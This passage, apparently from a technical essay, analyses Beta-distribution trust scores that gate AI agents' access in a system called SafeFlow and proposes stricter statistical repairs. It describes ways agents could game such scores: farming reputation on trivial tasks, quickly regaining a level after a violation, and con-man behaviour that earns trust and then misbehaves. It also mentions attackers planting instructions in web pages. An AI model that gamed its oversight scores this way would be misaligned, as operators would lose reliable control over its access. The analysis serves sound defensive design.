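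The posterior after 49 clean operations is Beta(50,1) however many times someone looked at the log, and the 64% would be right on average for agents whose true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. But operators' agents don't come from such a population. Operators also have to deal with the bad agents they promote, and there are more of these the more chances each agent gets. A 95% credible bound doesn't remove the problem, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 0.98 will eventually pass that gate too if checks on its growing record never end.

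### Tests that allow repeated checking

Statisticians have a remedy for this that works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the agent breaks a rule in at least 5% of operations. Each clean operation multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, a loss of four-fifths. If the claim is true, the bettor cannot expect to profit from any bet, however much money they have. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20.

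The operator promotes the agent when the money reaches 20 units. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives the general form, in which approving only once the money reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a wrong approval at or below α. The guarantee holds under any rule for when to stop, so the operator can check the money after every operation.

In this example, promotion takes 73 clean operations, and each violation adds about 39 more. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% would need about 120 operations on average. This is a modest increase over SafeFlow's 49, because the test only has to distinguish a 1% agent from a 5% agent. To protect against 2% agents, the bettor could use multipliers suited to a 0.5% agent. Promotion would then take 198 clean operations, each violation would add about 91, and a 0.5% agent would need about 370 on average.

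Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) checked a test of this type by simulation in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They generated 8,000 sequences of 500 missions from a system whose true success rate was exactly at the limit, 0.8, and tried several bet sizes. With a permitted error of 5%, at most 4.71% of the sequences wrongly passed. Their test doesn't need the missions to be independent, only that under the claim being tested, the chance of success on each mission, given everything that has happened before, is never above the limit.

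*agent-risk* (2026), which deals with changes to agents already in use, applies a rule of this kind to harm recorded in live operation. It also limits the opposite error by guaranteeing a minimum probability of passing for any agent whose rate of harm is low enough.

SafeFlow could not adopt such a test while keeping its window. The guarantee depends on counting every operation since the test began, and a window that drops old violations gives the agent new attempts. The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Of 100 agents with violation rates of 5%, up to five could pass on average. To limit the probability of promoting any of the 100 to at most 5%, the operator would need to wait for 2,000 units instead of 20, which takes 185 clean operations.

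### Using one record for several promotions

SafeFlow's rule does not restart the record after a promotion, so the same 49 clean operations could take an agent from level 5 to level 1 in four single steps. An agent with a constant violation rate of 5% would pass all four tests at the first attempt about once in 12 cases. If each step instead required 49 fresh operations, it would do so about once in 23,000 cases. For an agent with a 2% violation rate, restarting the count would lower the probability from 37% to 2%. With restarts, climbing four levels would take at least 196 clean operations, and good agents would often need more.

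A full window also makes it easy to recover from a violation. Suppose an agent commits a violation after 100 clean operations. SafeFlow demotes it immediately, but its window now holds 99 successes and one violation, so its score is 100/102, still above the threshold. The next time the agent lacks access to something, it qualifies for promotion again. If it fell several levels, the same record can take it back up one level at a time. At equal weights, an agent could commit one violation in every 100 operations and always have a passing score.

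The longer windows that SafeFlow uses for larger promotions also allow more violations at the same threshold, two in 150 and three in 200. A longer record narrows the uncertainty, and the lower credible bound rises from 0.954 with one violation in 100 to 0.962 with three in 200. But the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.98 falls from 60% to 57%.

The longer window can make a large promotion easier than a small one. Take an agent with two violations in its latest 100 operations and none in the 50 before those. Its score is 99/102 (0.9706) for a one-level promotion, which fails, and 149/152 (0.9803) for a two-level promotion, which passes. An operator could prevent this by requiring the agent to pass in both windows, or by raising the threshold with the size of the promotion.

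Restarting the record after a violation needs more care than restarting it after a promotion. Safety engineers face this choice when software fails during a test and someone fixes the fault. They can start the test again, or they can keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Keeping the record is the more cautious option, according to a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that Salako and Muhammad (2025) discuss in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

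A new agent that commits a violation on its tenth operation needs 89 more clean operations to pass the threshold if its record is kept, but only 49 if the record is restarted. For the agent with a full window, restarting is stricter, because keeping the record imposes no wait. A sensible rule would be to keep the violation in the record and also require a minimum number of new clean operations before the next promotion.

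### When operations are not independent

All of these figures treat operations as independent, and even a small correlation can change them a great deal. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the average of *n* outcomes is only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 operations and a correlation of 0.05, this is 100/5.95, or about 17. Seventeen clean operations would give a score of 18/19, or 0.947, well short of the threshold. A longer record hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. Even a correlation of 0.01 would cut 100 operations to about 50.

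Correlation can be less damaging than this. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the denominator of this formula, called the design effect, at 1.00 to 1.16 in their experiments. At 1.16, a hundred missions would be worth 86 independent ones. But their missions came from generators that produced separate retail and financial tasks. An agent that runs the same routine on the same competitor's website every morning might show much stronger correlation.

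The formula describes how much an average varies, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean record. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that describes runs directly with two parameters, the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another. If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of operations and has a 50% chance of another violation immediately after each one, its violations come in clusters with long clean stretches between them. In this model, its first 49 operations are all clean 26% of the time, compared with 8% if its operations were independent.

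In the extreme case, an agent keeps repeating its first outcome. An agent with a 5% chance of failing the first time would then have a 95% chance of producing a clean record of any length, and successes after the first would provide no further evidence of its reliability.

Salako and Zhao then ask what a skeptical assessor should conclude from a test without failures. In their example, the assessor assigns a 5% probability to outcomes being positively correlated, and they calculate the worst conclusion consistent with this doubt. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak and eventually falls towards zero.

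The fall occurs because, after enough successes, easy tests or undetected failures become a more probable explanation than a good system. If tests are independent, even a good system will probably fail at some point in a very long run, unless it is perfect. An unreliable system could pass every test if the tests are all too easy or the checker cannot detect its failures. This is a worst case, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary signs that the effect is much smaller if the assessor thinks the software may have no faults at all. For SafeFlow, it is still a good reason to test the verifier with known violations when an agent's log looks unusually clean.

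An operator can reduce the correlation between outcomes by counting each batch of similar operations once or by requiring a variety of tasks. Both slow down promotion, and someone has to decide which operations are similar. A log with no violations is little help with that decision, because it doesn't show whether violations would have come in clusters.

A sequential test that allows dependence only addresses the case of an agent whose chance of a violation stays high throughout the test. If the price agent cannot leak private data while it works on public pages, its chance of a leak during the test is zero, and the test will correctly pass it. But passing doesn't show whether the agent would leak order histories if it had access to them.

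### Rare, severe violations

Even if operations are independent and labels are perfect, a short record gives almost no information about rare events. An agent that leaks customer data once in every 1,000 operations completes 49 operations without a leak 95% of the time. An agent would need 2,994 operations without a leak to show with 95% probability that its leak rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

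Engineers of safety-critical software have worked with numbers like these for decades. The target for one safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Salako and Zhao note that reaching 99% confidence in that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, even if the tests are independent. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with self-driving cars. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously, but say that confirming a low enough failure rate could require an infeasible amount of driving.

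The uniform prior gives smaller requirements than a cautious assessor would accept. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, rather than choosing a complete prior. The method then finds the least favorable prior distribution consistent with those probabilities.

In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor wants to be about 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With the uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without failure. Their conservative method keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates. This raises the requirement to between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and between 52,320 and 62,567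 with the conservative method. For some choices of ranges, no run of successes after a single failure is long enough.

The two methods start from compatible beliefs, and the roughly tenfold difference between their results comes entirely from the shape of the prior within each range. An operator who uses the uniform prior to support a claim about rare leaks is relying on details of that shape that nobody has evidence for. The conservative method may be too strict for ordinary access decisions, but it shows how little of the apparent certainty comes from the log.

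Strigini (2025) explains in workshop slides why a small chance of a bad system can account for most of the risk. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every hundred flights. A passenger on a new model faces about a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident, nearly all of it from the bad models. Strigini adds that safe operation under strict monitoring should increase confidence.

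The same reasoning applies to agents. Say 10% of agents leak data in 1 operation out of 100 and the rest in 1 out of 10,000. The risk of a leak on a new agent's first operation is about 1 in 900. After 49 clean operations, the probability that the agent is one of the frequent leakers has fallen only from 10% to 6.4%. After 300, it is down to 0.6%, and the risk per operation is about 1 in 6,400. The price agent, however, had no private data to leak during its 300 operations, so its probability would stay at 10%.

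Schachter's scheme takes severity into account, but a long record can outweigh it. Before each action, the scheme multiplies the stakes, the estimated chance of failure and the uncertainty, and the agent asks for approval if the product is high. An agent with a posterior of Beta(85,8), which fails about one time in eleven, scores only about 0.002 on an action with the highest possible stakes (1), below the 0.003 that Schachter gives for an email the agent may send after a short delay. The uncertainty shrinks as the record grows, so the product can become small even when the agent often fails and the harm is great. Adding a separate limit on expected harm (the stakes times the chance of failure) would avoid this, though the operator would have to approve more high-stakes actions.

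Observation alone cannot establish very low rates, so part of the confidence has to come from other sources. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) traces this argument to debates about civil aviation software in the 1990s. For the price agent, those sources could be tests on invented customer records or a technical barrier that stops it from sending data outside the company. Both take work to build, but a barrier can lower the risk on the first day, before the agent has any track record with private data.

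Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose rolling out a new system in stages. Limiting the scale of operation keeps the risk acceptable, and safe operation at one scale supports a move to a larger one. In the 2021 version, they aim for moderate confidence that accidents are unlikely in the early phases, which is more realistic than proving long-term safety before anyone uses the system.

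The retailer could apply this idea by giving the agent access to a few order histories at a time, instead of everything at level 2, and adding more as the agent builds a record with them. But the first batch still needs justification from outside the log, because with no record on private data, the uniform prior gives the agent only a 50% chance of handling its first order history without a violation.

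## What weighting evidence by sensitivity does to the score

When every operation counts the same, the price agent's score rises as much for reading a page of shoe prices as it would for handling a customer's payment details correctly. The quickest way to a high score is then to do a lot of easy work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Scores can also become inflated without any attempt by the agent to game them, because most operators will sensibly give a new agent easy jobs first.

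*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) describes a 100-point score that sets how much an agent may spend. (The document is a vendor's individual Internet-Draft, which expired in September 2026.) Each successful payment adds half a point, whatever its value, up to a limit of 30 points. Sixty one-cent payments could therefore raise an agent's score from 35 to 65 and its limit for a single payment from $10 to $1,000.

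Sharif anticipates this and calls it trust farming. The draft makes the agent wait at least 7 days before the first of those two promotions and 14 before the second, but the agent can spend those three weeks making one-cent payments. A more useful check in the draft flags any payment more than five times the agent's historical average, which at least compares the new action with the old record. The flag deducts five points, though, and the agent could regain them with ten more small payments.

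*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents registered on public blockchains, recommends that the cost of changing a score should grow with the value the score controls. Weighting the evidence is one way to do this, and Jøsang and Ismail already proposed it for online sellers. Each report about a seller carries a weight, which the marketplace can tie to the value of the transaction so that trivial sales don't dominate the rating. After *n* good reports of weight *w*, the score is

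$$\frac{1+nw}{2+nw}$$

Fifty good reports of weight 0.1 count as five, and the score is 0.86 instead of 0.98.

The marketplace also has to decide how much money one unit of evidence stands for. If a seller has completed 100 honest sales at $20 each and one unit stands for $1,000, the sales add up to two units and the score is 0.75. If one unit stands for $10, the same sales add up to 200 units and the score is above 0.99. Jøsang and Ismail leave this choice open, and SafeFlow leaves a similar one open for agents.

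### SafeFlow's formula

In SafeFlow, an operation on information at a given level has the evidence weight

$$w = c\,e^{-k\,\cdot\,\text{level}}$$

where *c* and *k* are positive numbers. Smaller level numbers mean more sensitive information, so the weight grows as the level number falls. How fast it grows depends on *k*. One step towards more sensitive information multiplies the weight by $e^k$, which is about 2.7 when *k* is 1 and 7.4 when *k* is 2. The other number, *c*, scales all the weights together. Li and colleagues give no value for either, even for their own experiments, so anyone who builds the scheme has to choose both.

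For the example threshold of 0.98, the effect of any choice comes down to one condition. Let *S* be the total weight of the successes in the window and *V* the total weight of the violations. The agent passes when

$$\frac{1+S}{2+S+V}>0.98, \quad\text{that is, when } S>48+49V$$

If every weight is 1, this gives the same minimum of 49 clean operations as before. Figures below without a named source are calculations with the uniform prior.

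The weight depends on the information's label, and SafeFlow's labels are a poor measure of how much harm a leak would do. Information gets the same level as its producer. Under the starting levels in the experiments, a user's password therefore has the same level as a public web page, and the agent's working notes rank as more sensitive than either. With *k* = 1, a correct operation on the notes would count 2.7 times as much as one on the password.

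SafeFlow uses one number for two different properties. Li and colleagues started from lattice-based access control, an older security model. Applying it in full would mean tracking the integrity, confidentiality and availability of every piece of information separately, and they argue that so many checks would stall an agent. But a single number can't show that information is both private and from an untrusted source, such as a medical record attached to a stranger's email.

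The price agent would have the same problem if the verifier gave it a trimmed version of the order histories. The trimmed version is assigned the agent's own level, 3, so handling it well counts no more than reading a public page, even though that is the most relevant evidence the agent could produce before a promotion.

### What the weighted score estimates

Suppose the labels were right. Let $f_i$ be the share of the agent's operations that involve level *i*, $w_i$ the weight at that level, and $p_i$ the agent's true success rate there. If the record is long enough for the prior not to matter, the score settles at

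$$\frac{\sum_i f_i\,w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i f_i\,w_i}$$

The weighted score is an average of the agent's past success rates at each access level. A level counts for more if the agent has worked there often or if the operator has given it a high weight.

When each weight in the average is proportional to the harm a violation at that level would do, one minus the score is the harm the agent caused as a share of the harm it could have caused. An operator deciding whether an agent should continue its present work might well prefer this number to a plain count of violations.

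However, the score also changes with the mix of work, even if the agent's success rates stay the same. Suppose an agent at level 2 succeeds in 99.9% of its operations on level-3 information and 95% of those on level-2 information, and the level-2 operations make up a tenth of the total. Its score settles at 0.994 with equal weights, 0.988 with *k* = 1, and 0.977 with *k* = 2. Only the last of these fails the threshold. But if level-2 operations make up only a twentieth of the total, the score with *k* = 2 rises to 0.985 and the agent passes, although it is no better at handling sensitive material. Weighting makes it harder for success at easy work to mask failures, but how much harder depends on *k*, which Li and colleagues don't specify.

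Deciding on a promotion requires predicting how well an agent will do work it has never done. If this agent applies for level 1, its record contains no level-1 information, because SafeFlow hides that information from it. The share $f_1$ is therefore zero, and the success rate at level 1 drops out of the average for any choice of *c* and *k*. The weights can only make the score depend more on the agent's work at its current level, which may be a better guide than its work with public web pages but still differs from the work it would do at level 1.

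Weighting has even less effect on the price agent. All of its operations are at level 3, so they have the same weight, and weighting changes only how many public pages the agent has to read before it gets access to the order histories.

### How much evidence a weighted record holds

If 90 operations in a window of 100 have a weight of 0.2 and the other ten have a weight of 2, the total weight is 18 + 20 = 38.

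| Record | Score at equal weights | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| One violation, of weight 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| One violation, of weight 2 | 0.980 | 0.925 |

As intended, the weighted score separates two violations that a plain count treats as equal, and the serious one counts ten times as much. But the clean record also fails the threshold, because its total weight of 38 is less than the 48 the condition requires. An operator who sets the weights without checking the total could accidentally block every promotion.

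Ten operations supply more than half of the total weight here, so the score depends heavily on a few outcomes. Survey statisticians measure this effect with Kish's effective sample size, named after Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{38^2}{43.6}\approx 33$$

If the operations are independent and have the same success rate, the weighted average of these 100 outcomes is as uncertain as a plain average of 33 outcomes.

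The Beta formula treats the total weight as the number of observations. In this example the total is 38, which happens to be close to the effective sample size of 33. Multiplying every weight by ten raises the total to 380 and the clean record's score to 0.997, but the effective sample size is still 33 because the factor of ten cancels. In SafeFlow, that factor is *c*, and an operator can raise it to bring the score of any clean record as close to 1 as they like without new observations.

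Cairn, a platform where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have dealt with, avoids this by capping weights at 1 (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*). The weight reflects how strong the evidence is rather than how sensitive the work was. A rating gets a weight of 1 if the agent used the tool directly and 0.5 if it inspected the tool without running it.

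Cairn also treats the total weight as the number of observations, but because each weight is limited to between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed Kish's figure. Kish's formula divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so that sum is at most the total weight, and the result is at least the total weight. Cairn may therefore understate the amount of evidence in a weighted record, which is safer than overstating it.

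Cairn also pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. The score is a weighted average of the Beta mean and 0.5, in which the Beta mean's share is a confidence of *n*/(*n* + 3) and *n* is the total weight of the evidence. One completely negative rating of a new tool therefore lowers its score only to 0.458. If old ratings didn't fade, a tool would need 122 perfect ratings at full weight to score above 0.98, compared with 49 under the plain Beta mean. Cairn also leaves tools with a confidence below 0.3 out of its recommendations, but this is a weak test because two full-weight ratings are enough to pass it.

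### Who can rise

With both *c* and *k* set to 1, the system never promotes any agent. At level 3, each operation has a weight of only 0.05, so the weights of 100 clean operations add up to about 5 and the score is 0.857. The highest possible score is 0.936 at level 2 and 0.974 at level 1.

With *c* = 10 and *k* = 1, some promotions become possible. The table assumes that an agent works only with information at its own level and starts a new record at that level, which is stricter than SafeFlow's rule.

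| Agent's level | Weight of one operation | Clean operations needed to leave the level | Chance that an agent with a 5% violation rate completes them without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 263, more than the window holds | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 97 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 36 | 16% |
| 1 | 3.68 | 14 | 49% |

Promotion takes fewer clean operations as the information becomes more sensitive. An agent needs 97 clean operations to gain access to level-2 information but only 36 to gain access to level 1, the most sensitive level open to any agent. The 14 operations in the last row would lead to level 0, which SafeFlow reserves for the verifier. Li and colleagues write that higher trust should require sustained performance over time, but their weights work against that principle.

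Operations on sensitive information are probably more relevant than operations on public pages, which is a good reason to discount the public pages but not to count one sensitive operation as more than one trial. When 36 sensitive operations are weighted to equal 97 on public pages, the Beta formula treats the 36 as 49 trials and gives a 95% lower credible bound of 0.942. Counting each operation once gives 0.922.

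The same settings trap agents at level 4. Even 200 clean operations there add up to less than 37, so the longer windows that Li and colleagues suggest for larger promotions don't help. Since SafeFlow demotes an agent to level 4 for mishandling a level-3 web page, one false alarm from the verifier could leave it there permanently unless someone changes its level by hand.

Changing *c* and *k* does little to solve the problem. The weight at a level must exceed 0.48 for a full window of clean operations to be enough for promotion, but it can't exceed 1 if promotion is still to require at least 49 operations. Meeting both conditions at levels 4, 3 and 2 requires *k* to be below about 0.37, so an operation counts at most 1.44 times as much as one a level less sensitive. A steeper formula makes the high promotions too easy or the low ones impossible. With *k* = 2, for example, *c* would have to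 be almost 200 before any level-3 agent could rise, and an agent could then go from level 2 to level 1 after 14 clean operations.

The weights do correct one fault of the plain count, under which an agent with a full clean window can regain its level right after a violation. With *c* = 10 and *k* = 1, a violation at level 2 has a weight of 1.35, and the agent needs more than 114 units of success to outweigh it. Ninety-nine successes on public pages provide only 49 units. The agent would pass only if at least 77 of its other 99 operations were successes at level 2. An agent that works mostly on public pages and leaks an order history would therefore not regain its level until the violation leaves the window.

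### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to measure weights from the agent's own level. Work at that level would count as 1 and less sensitive work as less:

$$w = e^{-k\,(\text{information level}\,-\,\text{agent level})}$$

Weighting evidence by sensitivity removes the scale *c*, and every promotion takes at least 49 clean operations. The remaining number, *k*, also becomes easier to interpret. If an agent has a full window of clean operations, some at its own level and the rest one level less sensitive, it needs at least 18 at its own level to pass when *k* = 1 and at least 40 when *k* = 2. As *k* grows, the requirement approaches 49 and the less sensitive operations stop counting. An agent at level 4 could also earn its way back.

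Another form of normalization limits how much evidence one task can add. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents negotiate with each other over repeated episodes, and a beta reputation score tracks how trustworthy each counterpart has been. Every episode that yields evidence adds exactly one unit, however many events it contains. For the price agent, a task with 50 page visits would count once. The negotiation scheme also fades old evidence, which keeps its scores below 11/12, or about 0.92. This cap is harmless when the score only informs a negotiation, but an operator who combined the scheme with SafeFlow's threshold would again promote nobody.

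An operator could instead keep SafeFlow's weights and add a minimum number of operations, counted without weights. Johnson uses a similar separate count. Until an agent has enough interactions, its vote has the minimum weight and its contributions go into a queue for low-stakes topics with extra scrutiny, even if its score is perfect. A minimum of 49 in SafeFlow would rule out a promotion after 36 operations. But the count would have to include only work at the agent's own level. Otherwise an agent could again qualify through easy work, as it could if the low-stakes interactions that Johnson's newcomers begin with were enough to meet the minimum.

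Keeping a separate score for each level would make the weights unnecessary. *Intelligent AI Delegation* favors this direction, with reputation as a set of credentials for particular contexts instead of one number. Separate scores would take longer to build, since an agent that spends a tenth of its operations on level-2 information needs about 490 operations to collect 49 at that level. But they would prevent the price agent's 300 public pages from being mistaken for evidence about how it handles order histories.

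The threshold can also depend on sensitivity. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization for language-model agents, formalizes a rule that allows an action only if its risk is below the agent's current trust level. Reading public data has a low risk score, handling personal data has a high one, and changing or deleting stored data scores higher than reading it. More sensitive access then requires a higher trust score and therefore a longer clean record, the reverse of what SafeFlow's weights do.

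It seems better to use sensitivity to set the promotion threshold than to weight the evidence. The score then keeps its ordinary meaning as an estimated success rate, and the operator can decide separately how high that rate must be for each kind of access. SafeFlow's window would have to grow to make the highest thresholds reachable. The operator would still need some evidence from the new kind of work, because an agent could otherwise meet a higher threshold with more evidence from public pages.

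### Heavier penalties for violations

SafeFlow gives a success and a violation at the same level equal weight. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that grants agents short-lived permissions and withdraws them when trust falls. This design instead counts each success as 1 and each violation as a larger number, ω. At every step, it shrinks the old totals *a* (for successes) and *b* (for violations) by multiplying them by a forgetting factor γ, then adds 1 to *a* for a success or ω to *b* for a violation. The score is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

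Suppose the agent's true success rate is a constant ρ. On average, each step adds ρ to *a*, while forgetting removes (1 − γ)*a*. The total stops changing when the two are equal, and the same reasoning applies to *b*:

$$a^*=\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}, \qquad b^*=\frac{\omega(1-\rho)}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor 1 − γ cancels when we calculate the score, which leaves

$$\frac{a^*}{a^*+b^*}=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\omega(1-\rho)}$$

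Forgetting affects how quickly the score settles, but not its final value. With ω = 3, the score settles at 0.75 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and at about 0.13 for one that succeeds 30% of the time.

Nipu and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation that also includes an agent whose reliability collapses partway through. The simulated scores, averaged over 400 runs, differed from the formula's by a mean of 0.007. The simulation draws its outcomes from the same model as the proof, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test how real agents behave.

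In the long run, a penalty has the same effect as keeping ω at 1 and raising the threshold. To settle above 0.98 with ω = 3, an agent needs a true success rate above 2.94/2.96, or about 0.993. The limit is then one violation in 148 operations, instead of one in 50 with ω = 1. With ω = 10, it is about one in 491.

Increasing the penalty ω and raising the threshold affect agents with clean records differently, because the penalty multiplies violations and these agents have none. In SafeFlow, an agent could pass after 49 clean operations whether ω was 3 or 300, but raising the threshold to 0.993 would make it wait for about 147. A penalty therefore doesn't prevent the promotion of a bad agent that, by luck, has not yet committed a violation.

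When the window is short, a penalty has a strong effect after a violation. With one violation and 99 successes in SafeFlow's window, the agent passes only if 99 > 48 + 49ω, so the penalty ω must be below about 1.04. Any meaningful penalty therefore reduces the rule to refusing promotion to any agent with a violation in its last 100 operations. That may be a good rule, but an operator who wants it can state it directly without a Beta distribution.

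The case for a penalty is stronger when the verifier misses violations. An agent that breaks a rule in one operation out of ten scores 0.99 if the verifier catches only a tenth of its violations. If each recorded violation counts as ten, to include the nine that the verifier missed, the score settles at 0.908, close to the true rate of 0.9. The operator has to measure how much the verifier misses, for instance by planting known violations in the log. A penalty can't help with a kind of violation the verifier never catches.

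The penalty ω also multiplies the weight of false alarms. If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of a perfect agent's operations, the agent's score settles at 0.97 with ω = 3 and at 0.91 with ω = 10. With ω = 3, a false-alarm rate above about 0.7% would keep even a perfect agent's long-run score below 0.98. The right penalty depends on how well the verifier works, so a value copied from another system could easily be too high or too low.

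The penalty could also vary with sensitivity. Every success would count as 1, while a violation would count as 1 on a public page and perhaps 10 on an order history. In a window of 100 operations, one violation on a public page would leave the score at 0.980, and one on an order history would lower it to 0.901. This keeps the useful part of SafeFlow's weighting without letting 36 sensitive operations count as 49. An agent could still earn its whole clean record on public pages, so the operator would also need to require a minimum number of operations at the agent's own level.

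## Agents whose behaviour changes: models and simulations

A heavier penalty or a stricter threshold makes a beta score more cautious, but the score still assumes a single success rate that never changes, which is the model's weakest assumption. An operator can check the verifier's labels by planting known violations, and can limit correlation by counting each batch of similar operations once. Neither measure helps with a future change, because until it happens the agent's log looks the same as that of an agent that will never change. Agents can change for many reasons. For example, an attacker may insert false instructions into an agent's memory, its tasks may get harder, or a supplier may replace the model while the agent keeps its name.

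A plain count also reacts slowly once an agent has changed. Suppose the price agent has 300 clean operations and then starts breaking a rule every time. Its score stays above 0.98 through the first five violations. After 10,000 clean operations, it would stay above 0.98 through the first 203. (Figures without a named source are again calculations with the uniform prior.)

Calculating the score from only a window of recent operations shortens this delay. With SafeFlow's window of 100, two violations bring the score below the threshold whether the agent has completed 100 operations or 10,000. But each violation counts in full for 100 operations and then stops counting, so anyone who knows the window's length can work out when that will happen.

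### Letting old evidence fade

A forgetting factor γ removes old evidence gradually by shrinking the old totals at each operation. If *S* is the total weight of the successes, *V* that of the violations, and *x* the new result (1 for a success, 0 for a violation), the update is

$$S \leftarrow \gamma S + x, \qquad V \leftarrow \gamma V + (1-x), \qquad \text{score}=\frac{1+S}{2+S+V}$$

An operation from *k* steps ago has a weight of γᵏ, so the total weight of all past operations can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, and the factor works much like a window of the last 100 operations, except that old operations lose weight gradually instead of dropping out all at once.

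The same limit can make promotion impossible. As a clean record grows, *S* approaches 1/(1 − γ) and the score approaches

$$\frac{2-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}$$

The score can exceed 0.98 only if *S* exceeds 48, so γ must be above 47/48, or about 0.979. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) notes that Jøsang and Ismail ran simulations with factors of 0.9 and 0.7. Either factor would keep even a perfect agent's score below 0.98.

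This ceiling exists because the formula discounts real successes over time but not the imaginary violation in the prior. Johnson's protocol and the design by Nipu and colleagues discount the prior along with the observed record, so the imaginary violation also fades and the score of a clean record tends to 1 for any γ below 1.

| Forgetting factor | Highest total weight of evidence | Highest score, prior kept | Clean operations to pass 0.98, prior kept | Clean operations to pass 0.98, prior fades |
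|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | never passes | 17 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 0.972 | never passes | 30 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.981 | 160 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.990 | 66 | 40 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | approaches 1 | 49 | 49 |

If the prior fades, the faster the system discards evidence, the sooner it promotes a new agent. With a factor γ of 0.5, five clean operations would be enough, although the evidence behind the score could never total more than two operations. Keeping the prior is safer because a mistake in choosing γ then blocks promotions instead of granting them too easily. An operator who prefers a fading prior should add a minimum number of operations or a lower credible bound.

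### When forgetting improves the estimate

ElSalamouny and colleagues give a small example of the benefit of forgetting older outcomes. After five successes, a plain beta score is 0.86, and one failure lowers it only to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the same failure lowers the score from 0.75 to just under 0.5. The larger drop is better if the failure was the start of a change rather than bad luck.

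To find out when forgetting helps, ElSalamouny and colleagues test the score on a hidden Markov model, a simulated agent whose behaviour they can specify exactly. The agent is always in one of several states, each with its own success rate, and moves between states with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the successes and failures but not the states. They derive a formula for the average squared difference between the score and the true probability that the next operation succeeds.

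The worked example has four states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each operation, the agent stays in its state with probability *s* and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. If *s* is below 0.5, it is best to forget nothing, because the agent changes state so often that its long-run average predicts the next result better than its latest results do. (At *s* = 0.25, the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and the average is exactly right.) Forgetting helps when the agent changes less often. When *s* is above 0.9, the size of the error depends heavily on the choice of γ. If the agent never changes again, it is best to forget nothing.

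The formula gives the smallest error at a factor of roughly 0.87 for an agent that changes state about once in 100 operations, and about 0.95 for one that changes once in 1,000. Both factors are below 47/48, so either would make SafeFlow's threshold unreachable with the prior kept. Even at these factors, the typical error is 0.14 in the first case and 0.08 in the second, which is far too coarse for a threshold of 0.98.

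The example is extreme because its agent swings between perfect behaviour and constant failure. If an agent moves between success rates of 99.9% and 95%, the change takes longer to notice and the best factor is closer to 1. The operator still has to guess in advance how often the agent will change. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion to set γ = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of operations over which behaviour should be roughly constant, but note that it came with no method for estimating *m*.

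Their model also assumes that the agent changes state at random, whatever its score. This may describe a tool with occasional faults, but not an agent that waits for a promotion before misbehaving.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

In on-off behaviour, an agent acts well until its score is high, misbehaves, and then rebuilds the score. This can happen even if the agent isn't scheming. An attacker who can place text on the web pages that the price agent reads could wait months until the agent can open order histories, and only then add malicious instructions.

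Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, calculate what the behavior costs. Their con man cooperates until his score reaches a chosen level *T*, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. Under a plain beta score, each act of cheating costs him

$$\frac{T}{1-T}$$

further successes, which is 4 for a level of 0.8 and 49 for 0.98. The price is the same in the hundredth cycle as in the first. He also doesn't need to know how the operator has set up the system, because the price depends only on the level he wants to reach.

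Windows and forgetting do not solve this problem. With SafeFlow's window, an agent that completes 50 clean operations between violations gets back above the threshold every time. With a forgetting factor of γ = 0.99, it needs 67 clean operations if the prior stays at full strength and 40 if the prior fades. Salehi-Abari and White prove that con men can also exploit three other trust models indefinitely, two of which give recent behavior more weight.

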